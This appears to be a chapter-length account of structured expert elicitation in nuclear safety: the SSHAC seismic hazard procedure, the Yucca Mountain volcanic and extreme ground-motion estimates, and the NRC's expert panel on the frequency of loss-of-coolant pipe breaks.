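Budnitz and colleagues assigned experts to different roles. A proponent defends a model or hypothesis, as scientists usually do in journals. A resource expert knows a particular dataset or method, such as a geologist who has mapped the faults near the site. An evaluator hears both, challenges them, and decides how much credibility each interpretation deserves. A person may change roles, but everyone should know which role that person is in.

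A technical integrator, either one person or a team, turns these assessments into the distribution that enters the hazard calculation. The integrator is intellectually responsible for the result and must be able to explain and defend it.

Reviewers check both the science and the procedure. The committee preferred a participatory peer review panel, which follows the work from early on and can ask for changes along the way. Reviewers who see only a draft of the final report may discover a serious problem when it is too late to fix easily.

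The committee defined four levels of study, so that sponsors could match the effort to the importance and difficulty of the problem:

| Level | How the integrator learns what specialists think | Who evaluates the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads the literature and relies on experience | The integrator |
| 2 | Also contacts proponents and resource experts | The integrator |
| 3 | Also brings them together to debate | The integrator |
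| 4 | Organizes a panel of evaluators and leads their discussions | Each panel member, with the integrator combining their assessments |

At Level 4 the integrator is also a facilitator. The committee expected the job to take two or three people, because few individuals know both the earth science and how to question experts. Each panelist first gives a personal assessment and then estimates what the informed community would conclude. If the panelists do not agree on one distribution for the community, the facilitator normally weights their assessments equally, but may use unequal weights if equal ones would misrepresent the field.

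A sponsor can use different levels within one study. Budnitz and colleagues imagine a bridge in southern Illinois, where ancient earthquakes left traces in the Wabash Valley. For an ordinary bridge, the integrator could read earlier hazard studies and papers on the traces. For the largest suspension bridge in the Midwest, the sponsor might pay for a Level 3 workshop on how large and frequent the ancient earthquakes were, and use Level 1 for everything else.

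The committee relaxed the rule that analysts should ask only about observable quantities, because the rule would exclude questions about the long-run rate of earthquakes. It thought seismologists were comfortable enough with such rates to estimate them directly. The trouble with the recurrence parameters a and b suggests that being comfortable with a number is not enough to estimate it well. The committee's remedy was feedback, in which analysts show experts what their answers imply for earthquake rates and the final hazard, then let them revise.

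### A small logic tree

The integrator usually records the competing interpretations in a logic tree. Each fork is a question that specialists have not settled, and each branch is one possible answer, weighted by its credibility. The weights express epistemic uncertainty. The models on the branches include aleatory uncertainty, such as the scatter in shaking between similar earthquakes.

Suppose an integrator wants to estimate how often a site's peak acceleration exceeds 0.3 g (30% of the acceleration due to gravity). In source model A, relevant earthquakes occur once in 2,000 years. In source model B, a nearby fault is active and they occur once in 500 years. The integrator gives A a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3. In ground-motion model 1, which has a weight of 0.6, 2% of these earthquakes shake the site harder than 0.3 g. In ground-motion model 2, which has a weight of 0.4, 20% do.

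| Models | Combined weight | Calculation | Exceedances per million years | Weight × rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and 1 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 1/2,000 × 2% | 10 | 4.2 |
| A and 2 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 1/2,000 × 20% | 100 | 28.0 |
| B and 1 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 1/500 × 2% | 40 | 7.2 |
| B and 2 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 1/500 × 20% | 400 | 48.0 |

The last column adds up to a mean hazard of 87.4 exceedances per million years, or about one in 11,400 years. The median is 40 per million years. The combination of B and 2 has a weight of 12% but contributes 55% of the mean. Multiplying the weights assumes that an integrator who learned that B was correct would not change the weights on the ground-motion models. Where the two questions are linked, the ground-motion weights have to differ from branch to branch.

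The integrator's decision to exclude a model can change the result more than a small change in its weight. If the two ground-motion models had equal weights, the mean would rise by about 20%. If the integrator dropped model 2 as indefensible, the mean would fall to 19 per million years, less than a quarter of its original value. So reviewers should probably spend more time on which models the tree leaves out than on whether a weight should be 0.4 or 0.5.

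A real tree has many more forks, covering for example the boundaries of each source and its largest possible earthquake. The analyst calculates a hazard curve for every path, or for a random sample of paths if there are too many. Budnitz and colleagues recommended at least 200 samples, and more if the mean was above the 95th percentile. That can happen when a few improbable branches have very high rates. A decision-maker who saw only the mean would not know how much it depended on those branches, so the committee wanted analysts to report the whole distribution.

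### What the later guidance changed

When the committee published its recommendations, nobody had carried out its Level 4 procedure in full, though the committee had tried parts of it in workshops on ground motion. By 2012 the NRC could draw on about fifteen years of projects, and its guidelines set out the minimum steps a study must complete to qualify as Level 3 or 4.

Level 3 and 4 studies have three workshops. In the first, participants identify the important issues and the available data. In the second, proponents present and defend alternative models. The evaluators then build their own models in working meetings, and analysts run preliminary calculations. In the third workshop, the evaluators see which of their choices affect the calculated hazard most, and can reconsider them before the final run.

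The 2012 guidelines also distinguish the SSHAC process from classic expert elicitation, in which each expert answers separately and the analyst combines the answers. SSHAC experts share data, challenge one another and try to represent more than their own opinions. At Levels 1 to 3, the integrator need not ask anyone else for a probability. The SSHAC process therefore counts as expert elicitation mainly because it developed from it, although it still uses formal procedures to turn judgments into recorded probabilities.

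The current guidance, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018), calls for new studies to use it but does not invalidate studies done under earlier versions. It adds instructions for Levels 1 and 2, strengthens those for Level 3, and gives a stricter method for deciding when an old study needs updating. The emphasis had moved since 1997, when most of the advice concerned Level 4. Level 3 became especially important in the United States after March 2012, when the NRC wrote to plant owners following the Fukushima accident. According to PG&E's *Southwestern U.S. Ground Motion Characterization Project Plan*, the letter required an updated hazard analysis based on a Level 3 process for all operating nuclear plants.

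A Level 3 study of the Hanford Site in Washington State began in 2012 and ended in 2014. The site covers 1,518 square kilometers and contains several nuclear facilities, including a commercial power reactor, the Columbia Generating Station. The Department of Energy and the reactor's owner, Energy Northwest, shared the study. The project team held the three workshops and produced hazard curves for the rock beneath several locations. Engineers then needed separate calculations for each facility, because layers of soil and softer rock change the shaking before it reaches a building. They could use the results to check existing facilities and design new ones.

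Hanford shows that a team can complete the procedure in a few years and that one study can serve more than one owner. The committee's own criterion for success was that different groups applying the method independently would get results that overlapped within their uncertainty. Hanford did not test this, because a test would have required a second team to study the same site without seeing the first team's work.

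Ake and colleagues also report that analysts have used the process in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. This is good evidence that regulators and sponsors find it useful, but weaker evidence that it is accurate, especially since the people who assessed the method had often helped to develop it. Kevin Coppersmith, for example, was on the original committee and co-wrote the 2018 guidance.

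### Objections to the procedure

In its 1997 review, the National Research Council praised the separation of experts' roles, the use of skilled facilitators, and the committee's workshops. But it was not sure that experts could judge what the whole informed community would think. That community is hypothetical, since most of its members have not seen the data or attended the workshops, so nobody can check the estimate by asking them. Changing the target to technically defensible interpretations avoids this problem but gives the integrator more discretion to decide what is defensible.

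The committee relies mainly on documentation to prevent misuse of that discretion. An integrator must give reasons for including or rejecting each model, and peer reviewers can object while the integrator can still make changes. A formula would be easier to check, but someone still has to choose it, and Livermore's choice of equal weights let one expert dominate the average. The National Research Council thought combining opinions by judgment might be at least as valid as using the available formulas.

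Budnitz and colleagues admitted that participatory reviewers may lose their independence. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the National Research Council to comment on the committee's work in progress, the Council agreed only to limited contact because it feared becoming too involved in a report it would have to judge. A review panel that attends every workshop for two years is more closely involved than that. A sponsor who can afford it could add a second set of reviewers at the end, which the committee's guidance allows.

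Cost is a simpler objection. In 1997, Budnitz and colleagues mentioned budgets of a million dollars or more for the most important projects, and the National Research Council expected that only major critical facilities would use the full procedure. The council also thought some of the recommended statistics were more sophisticated than the data justified. The lower levels cost less, and several owners can share a regional study. But a sponsor who chooses Level 1 to save money gives up most of the debate that was supposed to prevent mistakes like those in the Livermore study.

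The effect of this discussion on the experts is harder to judge. The NUREG-1150 analysts feared that experts would drift toward the group's view, but SSHAC facilitators show the experts one another's assessments and encourage them to argue. After one of the committee's workshops, a participant said, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees." Budnitz and colleagues attributed much of the convergence to clearing up misunderstandings. They also warned against forcing agreement and told facilitators that a workshop had not failed if the experts still disagreed.

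Their explanation is plausible, since experts who use different definitions of distance or magnitude can seem to disagree when they do not. In the ground-motion workshops, the experts still differed over which single model they would choose, but gave similar weights when asked to consider the full range of models. This could be because discussion had helped them see the merits of other models, or because they had become reluctant to look unreasonable in front of colleagues. Telling these apart would require comparing the experts' estimates before and after discussion with later measurements.

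The SSHAC procedure does not require integrators to score individual experts on questions with known answers. Integrators choose evaluators for their reputation, knowledge and willingness to consider other people's models, and train them to recognize overconfidence. Performance weighting, the main alternative, uses such scores to set each expert's influence. A defender of SSHAC can argue that nobody will observe enough large earthquakes in the eastern United States to check a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, and that an evaluator's main task is to judge evidence rather than guess a number. But integrators could still test ground-motion experts on unseen recordings from smaller earthquakes or other regions. These tests could not prove the experts' estimates for rare, violent shaking right, but poor scores would be a reason to widen their distributions.

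## Yucca Mountain: probabilities below one in a million a year

Reactor analysts had struggled to estimate the probability of accidents expected once in 10,000 or a million years. For the proposed U.S. nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, the Department of Energy needed experts' estimates for events expected once in 100 million years.

Yucca Mountain is a ridge of volcanic rock in the Nevada desert, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. The Department of Energy planned to put canisters of high-level waste in some 40 miles of tunnels, roughly 300 meters below the crest and 300 meters above the water table. President Barack Obama shelved the program in 2010. NRC staff later finished their safety review but did not recommend construction, because the government did not fully control the land or hold the necessary water rights, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Report gives Yucca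 positive review, stops short of full endorsement*.

The figure of 100 million years came from the licensing rules. The department could leave an event out of its safety assessment if the event had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years. Spread evenly over that time, that chance is 1 in 100 million per year, a tenth of the level at which the second Kouts committee had urged caution about reactor risks.

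NRC staff expected the department to use expert elicitation but were wary of it. They had criticized the department's 1988 plan for studying the site because it relied on elicitation as a substitute for data. Kotra and colleagues warned that elicitation could become an excuse for not gathering more data.

### Ten volcano experts

Small volcanoes have erupted within 50 km of the mountain in the past two or three million years, some in Crater Flat, a neighboring basin. The main worry was that a dike, a sheet of magma that rises through a crack in the rock, could cut through the tunnels. In 1996 ten experts estimated how often this would happen. The project's report, *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, gives each expert's model and result.

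Each expert decided how many past volcanic events to count, including any hidden under sediment, and over what period. They also judged where future events were likely, how long the dikes would be and which way they would run. Analysts then divided the region into squares 1 km across. For each square, they multiplied the yearly rate of events by the chance that a dike from there would reach the repository. They then added up the results for all the squares.

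Here is a simple version with invented numbers. An expert counts 4 volcanic events in the past million years in a region of 2,000 square km and assumes that the next is equally likely to occur anywhere in it. A dike will hit the repository only if it starts within a certain 5 square km. The frequency of a hit is then 4/1,000,000 × 5/2,000, or 1 in 100 million per year.

Experts who were unsure about a choice put weighted alternatives in a logic tree, so each produced a distribution. The table gives the number of times a dike would hit the repository per billion years.

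| Expert | 5% point | Mean | 95% point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wendell Duffield | 0.087 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Alexander McBirney | 0.69 | 4.3 | 18 |
| George Walker | 0.97 | 5.8 | 15 |
| Mel Kuntz | 0.32 | 9.9 | 31 |
| Bruce Crowe | 0.74 | 11 | 35 |
| Richard Carlson | 1.0 | 14 | 45 |
| Richard Fisher | 3.4 | 18 | 41 |
| Michael Sheridan | 2.9 | 18 | 47 |
| William Hackett | 5.6 | 30 | 78 |
| George Thompson | 7.2 | 33 | 74 |
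| All ten, equally weighted | 0.54 | 15 | 49 |

The licensing cutoff is 10 per billion years, so the department had to include volcanism in its safety assessment. But the result was close, since four of the ten experts' means were below the cutoff and the combined 90% interval ran from about a twentieth of the cutoff to five times it. A fact sheet from the Yucca Mountain Project put the chance of disruption at about one in 63 million per year and gave the chance of no disruption to nine digits, as 99.9999984 percent, which is much more precise than the panel's estimate was.

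Duffield's estimate was the lowest because his model relied heavily on the recent past and confined most future events to Crater Flat. Other experts extended the high rate in Crater Flat outward toward the repository. Differences between experts accounted for only about a third of the total variance. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the largest part of that came from estimating a rate from a handful of events.

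To check whether a different panel would have given a different answer, the analysts also simulated 1,000 panels by drawing ten names at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed. The combined mean changed little, and they concluded that repeating the whole study would probably give a similar result. That conclusion assumes that the ten were typical of qualified experts. But all ten had seen the same data and taken part in the same study, so the simulation could not reveal a mistake they all shared.

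A magnetic survey in 1999 suggested that more volcanoes lay buried near the mountain than the panel had assumed. Geologists calculated that undetected volcanoes in the basin to the east could raise the mean probability tenfold. The project reconvened the panel in 2004 and, according to Coppersmith, Jenni and colleagues, restarted the elicitation from the beginning. It also drilled into suspected volcanoes and dated the rock.

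*The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008) reports that most of the buried volcanic rock was more than 5 million years old, and that the youngest buried group, about 3.9 million years old, was 20 to 25 km to the south. There had been no recent volcanism to the east. The new mean was slightly higher and the median slightly lower, but the 90% interval widened to about 0.6 to 100 per billion years. The experts were less certain than in 1996 despite having more data, because they considered a broader set of models of when and where volcanoes form. The 1996 intervals were therefore probably too narrow, even though drilling had ruled out the most alarming possibility.

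### Stronger shaking than anyone had recorded

The department's earthquake study had more serious trouble. It took three years, ended in 1998, and was the first to use the SSHAC procedure at Level 4, the most elaborate. Six teams of three experts described the earthquake sources, and seven experts estimated ground motion, according to Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2006), in *Report of the Workshop on Extreme Ground Motions at Yucca Mountain*. The experts concentrated on shaking expected once in 10,000 years. Analysts later extended their models to once in 100 million years, with the results that Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain*, give for a reference site at the depth of the repository:

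| Yearly probability of stronger shaking | Peak acceleration | Peak velocity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 3 g | 3 m/s |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 g | 6.5 m/s |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 g | 13 m/s |

Peak velocity is the ground's highest speed during an earthquake. In a collection of more than 100,000 earthquake recordings, the highest peak velocity was 3.2 m/s, from the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, and the highest acceleration was 2.4 g. A later earthquake in Japan reached 4 g. In 2006 the workshop's organizers wrote that at least some qualified seismologists thought the extreme values were physically impossible, and by 2013 they wrote that most thought so.

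Some people on the project argued that the values did no harm as long as the repository still met its safety limit. Leon Reiter of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, which oversaw the science, rejected this. He said unrealistic estimates of shaking could distort engineers' understanding of how the repository would behave, lead to unreasonable costs and undermine scientific confidence.

### How the numbers got so high

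Large earthquakes on the nearby faults happen roughly once in 50,000 to 100,000 years. To estimate shaking with an annual probability of 1 in 100 million, the analysts therefore needed only the strongest shaking in about 1,000 such earthquakes. They did not try to imagine the worst shaking in 100 million years, which is about ten times as long as the mountain has existed. But seismologists have far fewer than 1,000 recordings made close to large earthquakes, and very few from faults of this type.

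The experts filled the gap with a log-normal distribution. It has no upper limit, so an analyst who considers low enough probabilities will eventually reach any velocity, however absurd.

The result also becomes very sensitive to the width of the distribution. In one simplified model by Hanks and colleagues, a large earthquake happens every 30,000 years and the median peak velocity at the repository is 0.125 m/s. About two-thirds of the earthquakes produce a peak velocity within a factor of 2 of the median. The last column below uses an invented factor of 2.9 instead.

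| Yearly probability | Share of earthquakes that shake harder | Velocity, factor of 2 | Velocity, factor of 2.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30% | 0.18 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| 1 in a million | 3% | 0.47 m/s | 0.90 m/s |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.3% | 0.86 m/s | 2.2 m/s |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.03% | 1.4 m/s | 4.6 m/s |

The two versions differ by about 20% in the first row and by a factor of more than 3 in the last. Experts who were unsure of the width gave some weight to wide distributions, which dominated the mean at very low probabilities.

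Anderson, one of the seven ground-motion experts, made this worse near the end of the study by greatly increasing his uncertainty about shaking close to a fault. He wanted to allow for the possibility that all the models were wrong, and he worried that they conflicted with evidence from precariously balanced rocks, which implied weaker shaking. But he widened his distribution equally in both directions, and the higher values raised the mean. At a probability of 1 in a million per year, his estimates accounted for about half of the total acceleration hazard. Hanks and colleagues stress that this was only one cause of the extreme values.

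The SSHAC committee had relied on feedback to catch such problems, but the Yucca Mountain experts did not know what their models implied at very low probabilities, and none of them considered an upper limit on ground motion. In the next Level 4 study, for Swiss nuclear plants, the ground-motion experts had to specify one.

Analysts often cut a distribution off at two or three standard deviations above the median. Hanks and colleagues found no justification for this, because recorded velocities follow the log-normal curve out to at least three standard deviations. Gabriel Toro, who reanalyzed the study for the 2004 workshop, found that a cut at three standard deviations would not significantly change the hazard at 1 in 100 million.

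### Physical limits and balanced rocks

The department set up a committee in 2003 to investigate the extreme values and then paid for a five-year, $5 million research program. The program's scientists looked for evidence that did not depend on the tail of a fitted curve.

Rock breaks under enough stress, which limits how violently an earthquake can shake it. Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007), in *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain*, calculated a worst case for the Solitario Canyon Fault, at the foot of the mountain. They assumed the fault released nearly all its stress, and chose rupture speeds at which waves from all parts of the fault would reinforce one another at the repository. The fault slipped 15 meters in this calculation, more than twice as far as in any known earthquake of the same type.

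The resulting limits on peak velocity were 5.8 m/s if the rock stayed elastic and 3.6 m/s if it yielded. Even more extreme assumptions about stress and friction would raise these velocities by a third, still far below 13 m/s. Other scientists ran different computer codes on simplified versions of the problem, and their results largely agreed with one another. The 1998 study's mean estimate passes 3.6 m/s at about 3 in 10 million per year, but its median stays below 3.6 m/s even at 1 in 100 million, so the impossible values came from the upper part of the experts' distribution.

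The committee also looked for evidence that strong shaking had not occurred. Much of the repository rock is full of cavities that volcanic gas left when the rock cooled about 12.8 million years ago. Strong shaking would have cracked the rock around these cavities, but geologists found no such damage. Engineers estimated from laboratory tests and computer models that the ground would have to move at 1.0 to 2.3 m/s to cause this damage if the rock is relatively weak, or at 1.7 to 4.8 m/s if it is stronger.

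Hanks and colleagues used the cavities to test the hazard estimate. In their worked example, the 1998 mean hazard implies a 4.5 in a million chance of damage each year. Over 12 million years that would be 54 damaging earthquakes on average, so the cavities would almost certainly not have survived. For even a 5% chance of survival, the average can be no more than 3, by the same rule that applies to the 300 reactor-years without a core melt. The hazard must therefore be at least 18 times lower, or only 2.7 times lower if the rock is stronger than the example assumes.

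Researchers also documented about 100 precariously balanced rocks on the mountain's west face. They calculated how much shaking would topple some of them, and used isotopes that cosmic rays produce in exposed rock to estimate how long each had been unstable. Most estimates were between 50,000 and 80,000 years, and one was at least 180,000. These rocks would have had a 5% chance of still standing only if the hazard were about 5 to 39 times lower than the 1998 mean.

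The balanced rocks are evidence about shaking with yearly probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5,000. That range includes the 1 in 10,000 the study was designed for, so extrapolation cannot fully explain the overestimate. Hanks and colleagues mainly blame the ground-motion models of the 1990s, since newer models, based on many more recordings, predict weaker shaking. The weak point in this argument is the rocks' ages. A coating called desert varnish has been forming on them for only about 15,000 years, and if they became unstable that recently, they do not show that the estimate was too high.

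The committee learned from old nuclear tests what extreme shaking does to a landscape. In 1968 the government exploded a megaton bomb called Boxcar under a mesa on the neighboring test site. Such explosions shake the ground close by at 5 to 10 m/s, and this one knocked boulders about 5 meters across off a cliff 1.5 km away. The slopes below Yucca Mountain's cliffs have only scattered boulders, some of which have lain there for hundreds of thousands of years.

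The participants did not find the error in three years of workshops because none of them had data on such violent shaking. Scientists found it by comparing the results with the strength of rock and the age of the landscape. Undamaged cavities and standing boulders can show that an estimate of shaking is too high, but they would also have been consistent with an estimate that was too low.

The volcanic estimate is harder to check. Geologists have not detected a dike in the rock where the repository would go. If the rate has been constant for 12.8 million years, this rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 2 in 10 million per year, roughly 15 times the 1996 panel's mean. A true rate ten times higher or lower than the panel's estimate would also be consistent with this evidence.

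## How often large reactor pipes break

Reactor pipes crack and leak often enough to leave a record, so engineers who study them have more evidence than the Yucca Mountain geologists had. But when the NRC asked a panel in 2003 how often medium and large breaks would happen in the piping that holds a commercial reactor's coolant, no one had ever seen such a break.

The NRC requires every U.S. plant to be able to cool its core after a loss-of-coolant accident, which is a break that drains coolant faster than the plant's normal supply can replace it. This applies even if the plant's largest coolant pipe breaks completely and water pours out of both ends. In most pressurized-water reactors, which keep their coolant from boiling and make steam in a separate loop, that pipe is about 30 inches across. Engineers widely consider such a break extremely unlikely, and preparing for it takes money and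 attention that could go to more likely accidents. The NRC was considering basing the requirement on a smaller break, so it needed to know how the frequency of breaks falls as their size increases. Its final report, *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, came out in April 2008.

### Why data and models fell short

Analysts already had two ways to estimate these frequencies. One was to count leaks and multiply by the chance that a leaking pipe breaks completely. An earlier NRC study put that chance at 2.5 divided by the pipe's diameter in millimeters, or 1 in 100 for a 250 mm pipe. But that formula was based on fatigue cracks in metal, and some pipes burst without leaking first. In 1986 an 18-inch feedwater pipe at Surry burst because of corrosion, and hydrogen explosions later burst pipes at plants in Japan and Germany.

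Rates can also change over time. When corrosion cracking spread through boiling water reactors around 1980, plants found cracks at about ten times the earlier rate for roughly four years. Repairs and changes in water chemistry then brought the rate below its old level.

The other way was to simulate cracks growing under stress. These fracture models are very sensitive to their inputs. In one comparison, moving a crack from tough stainless steel to more brittle weld metal changed the calculated chance of failure by a factor of up to 100,000.

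WASH-1400 estimated 3 large breaks per 10,000 years of plant operation, relying mostly on records from oil and gas pipelines. Excavation work sometimes damages those pipelines, and operators inspect them less rigorously than reactor piping. NRC staff thought a panel of experts could combine the service record and the fracture models with knowledge of how plants are built and maintained.

### Twelve experts and five base cases

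The NRC first tried the procedure on its own staff. They filled in a questionnaire without an interview, which lowered the quality of their answers. For the real panel, the organizers listed 55 qualified people, approached 25 and chose 12. The panelists came from reactor and power companies, engineering consultancies, two U.S. national laboratories, the Swedish nuclear regulator and a German reactor safety institute. All had at least 25 years of relevant experience. None worked at a university, and four were mainly consultants to the NRC.

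The study covered six sizes of break in plants at 25, 40 and 60 years old. It included parts other than pipes, such as the reactor vessel and the thin tubes in steam generators. It left out earthquakes and other rare loads, stuck valves, and deliberate violations of safety rules, so the results understate the total frequency of these accidents.

Four of the panelists then calculated break frequencies for five precisely defined pipe systems, called the base cases. Two were from boiling-water reactors and three from pressurized-water reactors.

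Bengt Lydell and William Galyean worked from service data. Galyean found no such accidents in 2,647 reactor-years of U.S. operation. Following a standard statistical convention, he counted zero as half an event, which gave a rate of about 1.9 per 10,000 reactor-years. He divided this rate among the plant's systems according to their share of past cracks and leaks, and assumed that each step up in break size made a break about a third as likely. Lydell calculated a break rate for each weld by multiplying its rate of cracks and leaks by the chance that one would lead to a break, then added up the rates for all the welds in the system.

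David Harris and Vic Chapman used fracture models. For one nozzle, their estimates of how often the smallest breaks occur differed by a factor of about 10 million. Harris had assumed that a protective sleeve inside the nozzle had failed, while Chapman assumed it was intact. When Harris assumed an intact sleeve instead, the difference fell to a factor of about 1,000. For the same size of break, Lydell's and Galyean's estimates were within a factor of 10 of each other in every base case, partly because they used overlapping data and similar methods.

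All four explained their assumptions and results to the rest of the panel. Most panelists who used the base cases chose the ones calculated from service data.

### Ratios instead of frequencies

Each panelist listed the systems most likely to break, picked a base case for each, and estimated how many times more or less likely a break in that system was than in the base case. The organizers did not ask panelists for the frequency of an event that nobody had seen.

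In the report's example, a panelist compares how often breaks occur in the pipes that remove heat after shutdown and in the hot leg, the large pipe that carries hot water out of the reactor vessel. The panelist's ratios for the six break sizes, from smallest to largest, are 100, 50, 20, 10, 5 and 0. The ratios fall because most past damage in the shutdown system came from vibration, which tends to cause small breaks. The last ratio is 0 because the pipes are too narrow for the largest break. If the base-case frequency of the smallest break in the hot leg were 1 in 10 million per year, the panelist's estimate for the shutdown system would be 1 in 100,000 per year.

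Each panelist gave a middle value and a 90% range for each ratio. The staff multiplied the ratios by the base-case frequencies and added the results across systems.

The organizers had only weak evidence for their belief that people judge ratios more accurately than very small frequencies. In a training exercise, panelists and staff gave 90% ranges for facts about older American men. About 71% of the ranges contained the right answer for ratios of disease rates, compared with 61% for the rates themselves. But the best result, 82%, came from a question about a plain count, the number of men aged 65 or over. Asking for ratios also means that an error in a popular base case affects the estimates of everyone who uses it.

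Each panelist had one to four months to prepare, then spent a full day with a team that included an elicitation specialist and engineers. The team often found that a panelist's numbers contradicted their reasons, and panelists had another one to four months to fix such problems. At a later meeting, the staff presented preliminary estimates and the reasons behind unusual ones, and invited changes. Only a few panelists made any.

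### The estimates

The staff calculated a total for each panelist and reactor type, then combined the totals across panelists. The table gives the combined estimates, in accidents per billion years of plant operation, for plants about 25 years old, the average age at the time.

| Reactor and size of opening | 5% point | Median | Mean | 95% point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boiling water, over ½ inch | 33,000 | 300,000 | 650,000 | 2,300,000 |
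| Boiling water, over 7 inches | 86 | 2,200 | 7,300 | 29,000 |
| Boiling water, over 18 inches | 7.7 | 290 | 1,500 | 5,900 |
| Boiling water, over 41 inches | 0.0063 | 0.29 | 6.3 | 18 |
| Pressurized water, over ½ inch | 690,000 | 3,900,000 | 7,300,000 | 23,000,000 |
| Pressurized water, over 7 inches | 14 | 310 | 1,600 | 6,100 |
| Pressurized water, over 14 inches | 0.41 | 12 | 200 | 580 |
| Pressurized water, over 31 inches | 0.035 | 1.2 | 29 | 81 |

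By the mean estimates, a pressurized-water reactor has a small break about once in 140 years and a complete break of its largest pipe about once in 34 million years. In a boiling-water reactor, only a ruptured vessel could produce the largest opening. The WASH-1400 estimate for large breaks is about 40 times the mean estimate for openings over 7 inches in boiling-water reactors and nearly 190 times the corresponding mean for pressurized-water reactors.

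The panel's estimates can be compared with operating data only for the smallest breaks. For boiling water reactors, the panel's mean is less than 20% above the observed rate through 2006. For pressurized-water reactors, it is about twice the observed rate, largely because panelists expected a newer kind of corrosion cracking to cause more small breaks. This is a weak test, since the panelists had most of the same data when they made their estimates.

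For the largest breaks, the 95th percentile is more than 2,000 times the 5th percentile. That range covers only the uncertainty that the panelists expressed individually. The staff reported the disagreement among panelists separately, as confidence intervals around the combined figures. Some of these intervals spanned a factor of 1,000.

### Correcting for overconfidence

In the training exercise, 206 of the 299 ranges (69%) contained the right answer, short of the intended 90%. NRC staff concluded that the panelists' ranges for pipe breaks were probably also too narrow, and widened some of them.

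For each reactor type and break size, the analysts calculated the geometric mean of the panelists' ratios of 95% point to median. They raised any smaller ratio to that level and left the rest unchanged, then treated the lower end of the range in the same way. This correction raised the means but not the medians. For example, if a panelist's 95% point is 10 times the median and the geometric mean ratio is 30, the correction roughly triples that panelist's mean, assuming a log-normal curve. The effect across the whole panel was modest because only the narrower ranges changed.

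The staff also tried assuming that every 90% range had only a 50% chance of containing the truth. Under this assumption, their formula raised a panelist's upper end from 10 times the middle value to about 275 times. The staff rejected the resulting increases as unsupportable. But the assumption was plausible, since they also cited research in which such ranges contained the truth only 30% to 70% of the time.

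### Which average to use

The method of averaging the panelists' estimates affected the results more than anything else the staff tested. The staff used geometric means, which were close to the median panelist's estimate. Taking arithmetic means, or averaging the panelists' whole distributions as the NUREG-1150 analysts had done, gave significantly higher group means and 95th percentiles.

The NRC hired the statistician Corwin Atwood and Alan Brothers, a decision analyst at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, as outside reviewers of the draft. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, shows the size of the effect with made-up estimates in which five experts put a frequency at about 1 in a million and a sixth disagrees.

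| Sixth expert's estimate | Arithmetic mean, per million | Geometric mean, per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 times lower | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 10 times lower | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 10 times higher | 2.55 | 1.53 |
| 100 times higher | 17.5 | 2.25 |

In the last row, the arithmetic mean is nearly eight times the geometric mean. The real panelists' estimates often differed by several powers of ten, so the two means of their estimates could easily differ this much.

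A difference of that size could change what a regulator requires. Suppose the NRC had relaxed its requirements for breaks expected less than once in 100,000 years. Based on the mean estimates for pressurized-water reactors, the relaxed requirements would apply to breaks above a limit between 3 and 7 inches. If every mean were ten times higher, that limit would be between 7 and 14 inches, and plants would have to keep full protection against larger breaks.

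NRC staff argued that a group estimate should lie near the middle of the group's answers, not near the highest ones. They assumed that the panel as a whole leaned neither high nor low. The training exercise supported this to some extent, because the group's combined answers were closer to the truth than most individual ones. But the exercise used questions about health statistics, so it could not show whether pipe specialists share a bias about pipes.

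Brothers agreed with the staff's choice. He doubted that all the panelists were equally expert on every question, which weakens the case for counting a high estimate in full. He also thought the geometric mean would avoid needless costs if the high estimate was an anomaly. But if the high estimate was right, the arithmetic mean would be the safer basis for deciding whether to relax a rule.

### The reviewer's doubts and the NRC's answer

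Brothers was more critical of the overconfidence correction. He pointed out that people who are overconfident about unfamiliar facts may be well calibrated in their own field, and that asking for ratios may itself reduce overconfidence. He suggested that the staff might do better to use the panelists' ranges without adjustment. One version of the correction sorted panelists into groups by the width of their ranges, and he objected that this looked like fitting the data instead of following a rule. He added that more discussion among the panelists might have made their answers more consistent.

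The staff kept a correction for overconfidence in their main estimates, arguing that overconfidence among experts is well established. They used the version based on the panel's typical range, which follows a rule. Neither side had direct evidence of whether these panelists were overconfident, because nobody had tested them, or the NUREG-1150 panelists, in their own fields. The staff also corrected calculation errors that Atwood had found and ran further checks that the two reviewers had proposed.

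The NRC opened the draft to public comment in October 2005. In the final report, it declined to recommend one set of frequencies for every purpose and left users to choose among the results. The NRC was thus candid about how much the results depended on the averaging rule, but users can also pick the rule that gives a convenient answer.

### How the NRC used the results

When NRC staff chose the break sizes for the proposed cooling rule, they considered the results of all the alternative calculations as well as the main estimates. They expected to do the same when updating the pipe-break frequencies in plant risk assessments.

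The NRC returned to the estimates when it considered allowing more highly enriched fuel and needed to know whether its proposed break sizes still made sense. Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) recalculated the main base cases with a newer fracture model in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*. Their results fell within or below the original range. No break occurred in the hot leg simulations, so they could give only an upper limit on how often the hot leg breaks.

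They also updated the frequencies with service data from 2005 to mid-2024. For the three largest break sizes, the new estimates were at most a tenth of the panel's. They credited the decrease to better materials, more inspections and changes in water chemistry. The panel had expected breaks of these sizes to become more frequent, with its mean estimates rising by factors of about 1.3 to 2.6 between plant ages of 25 and 40 years.

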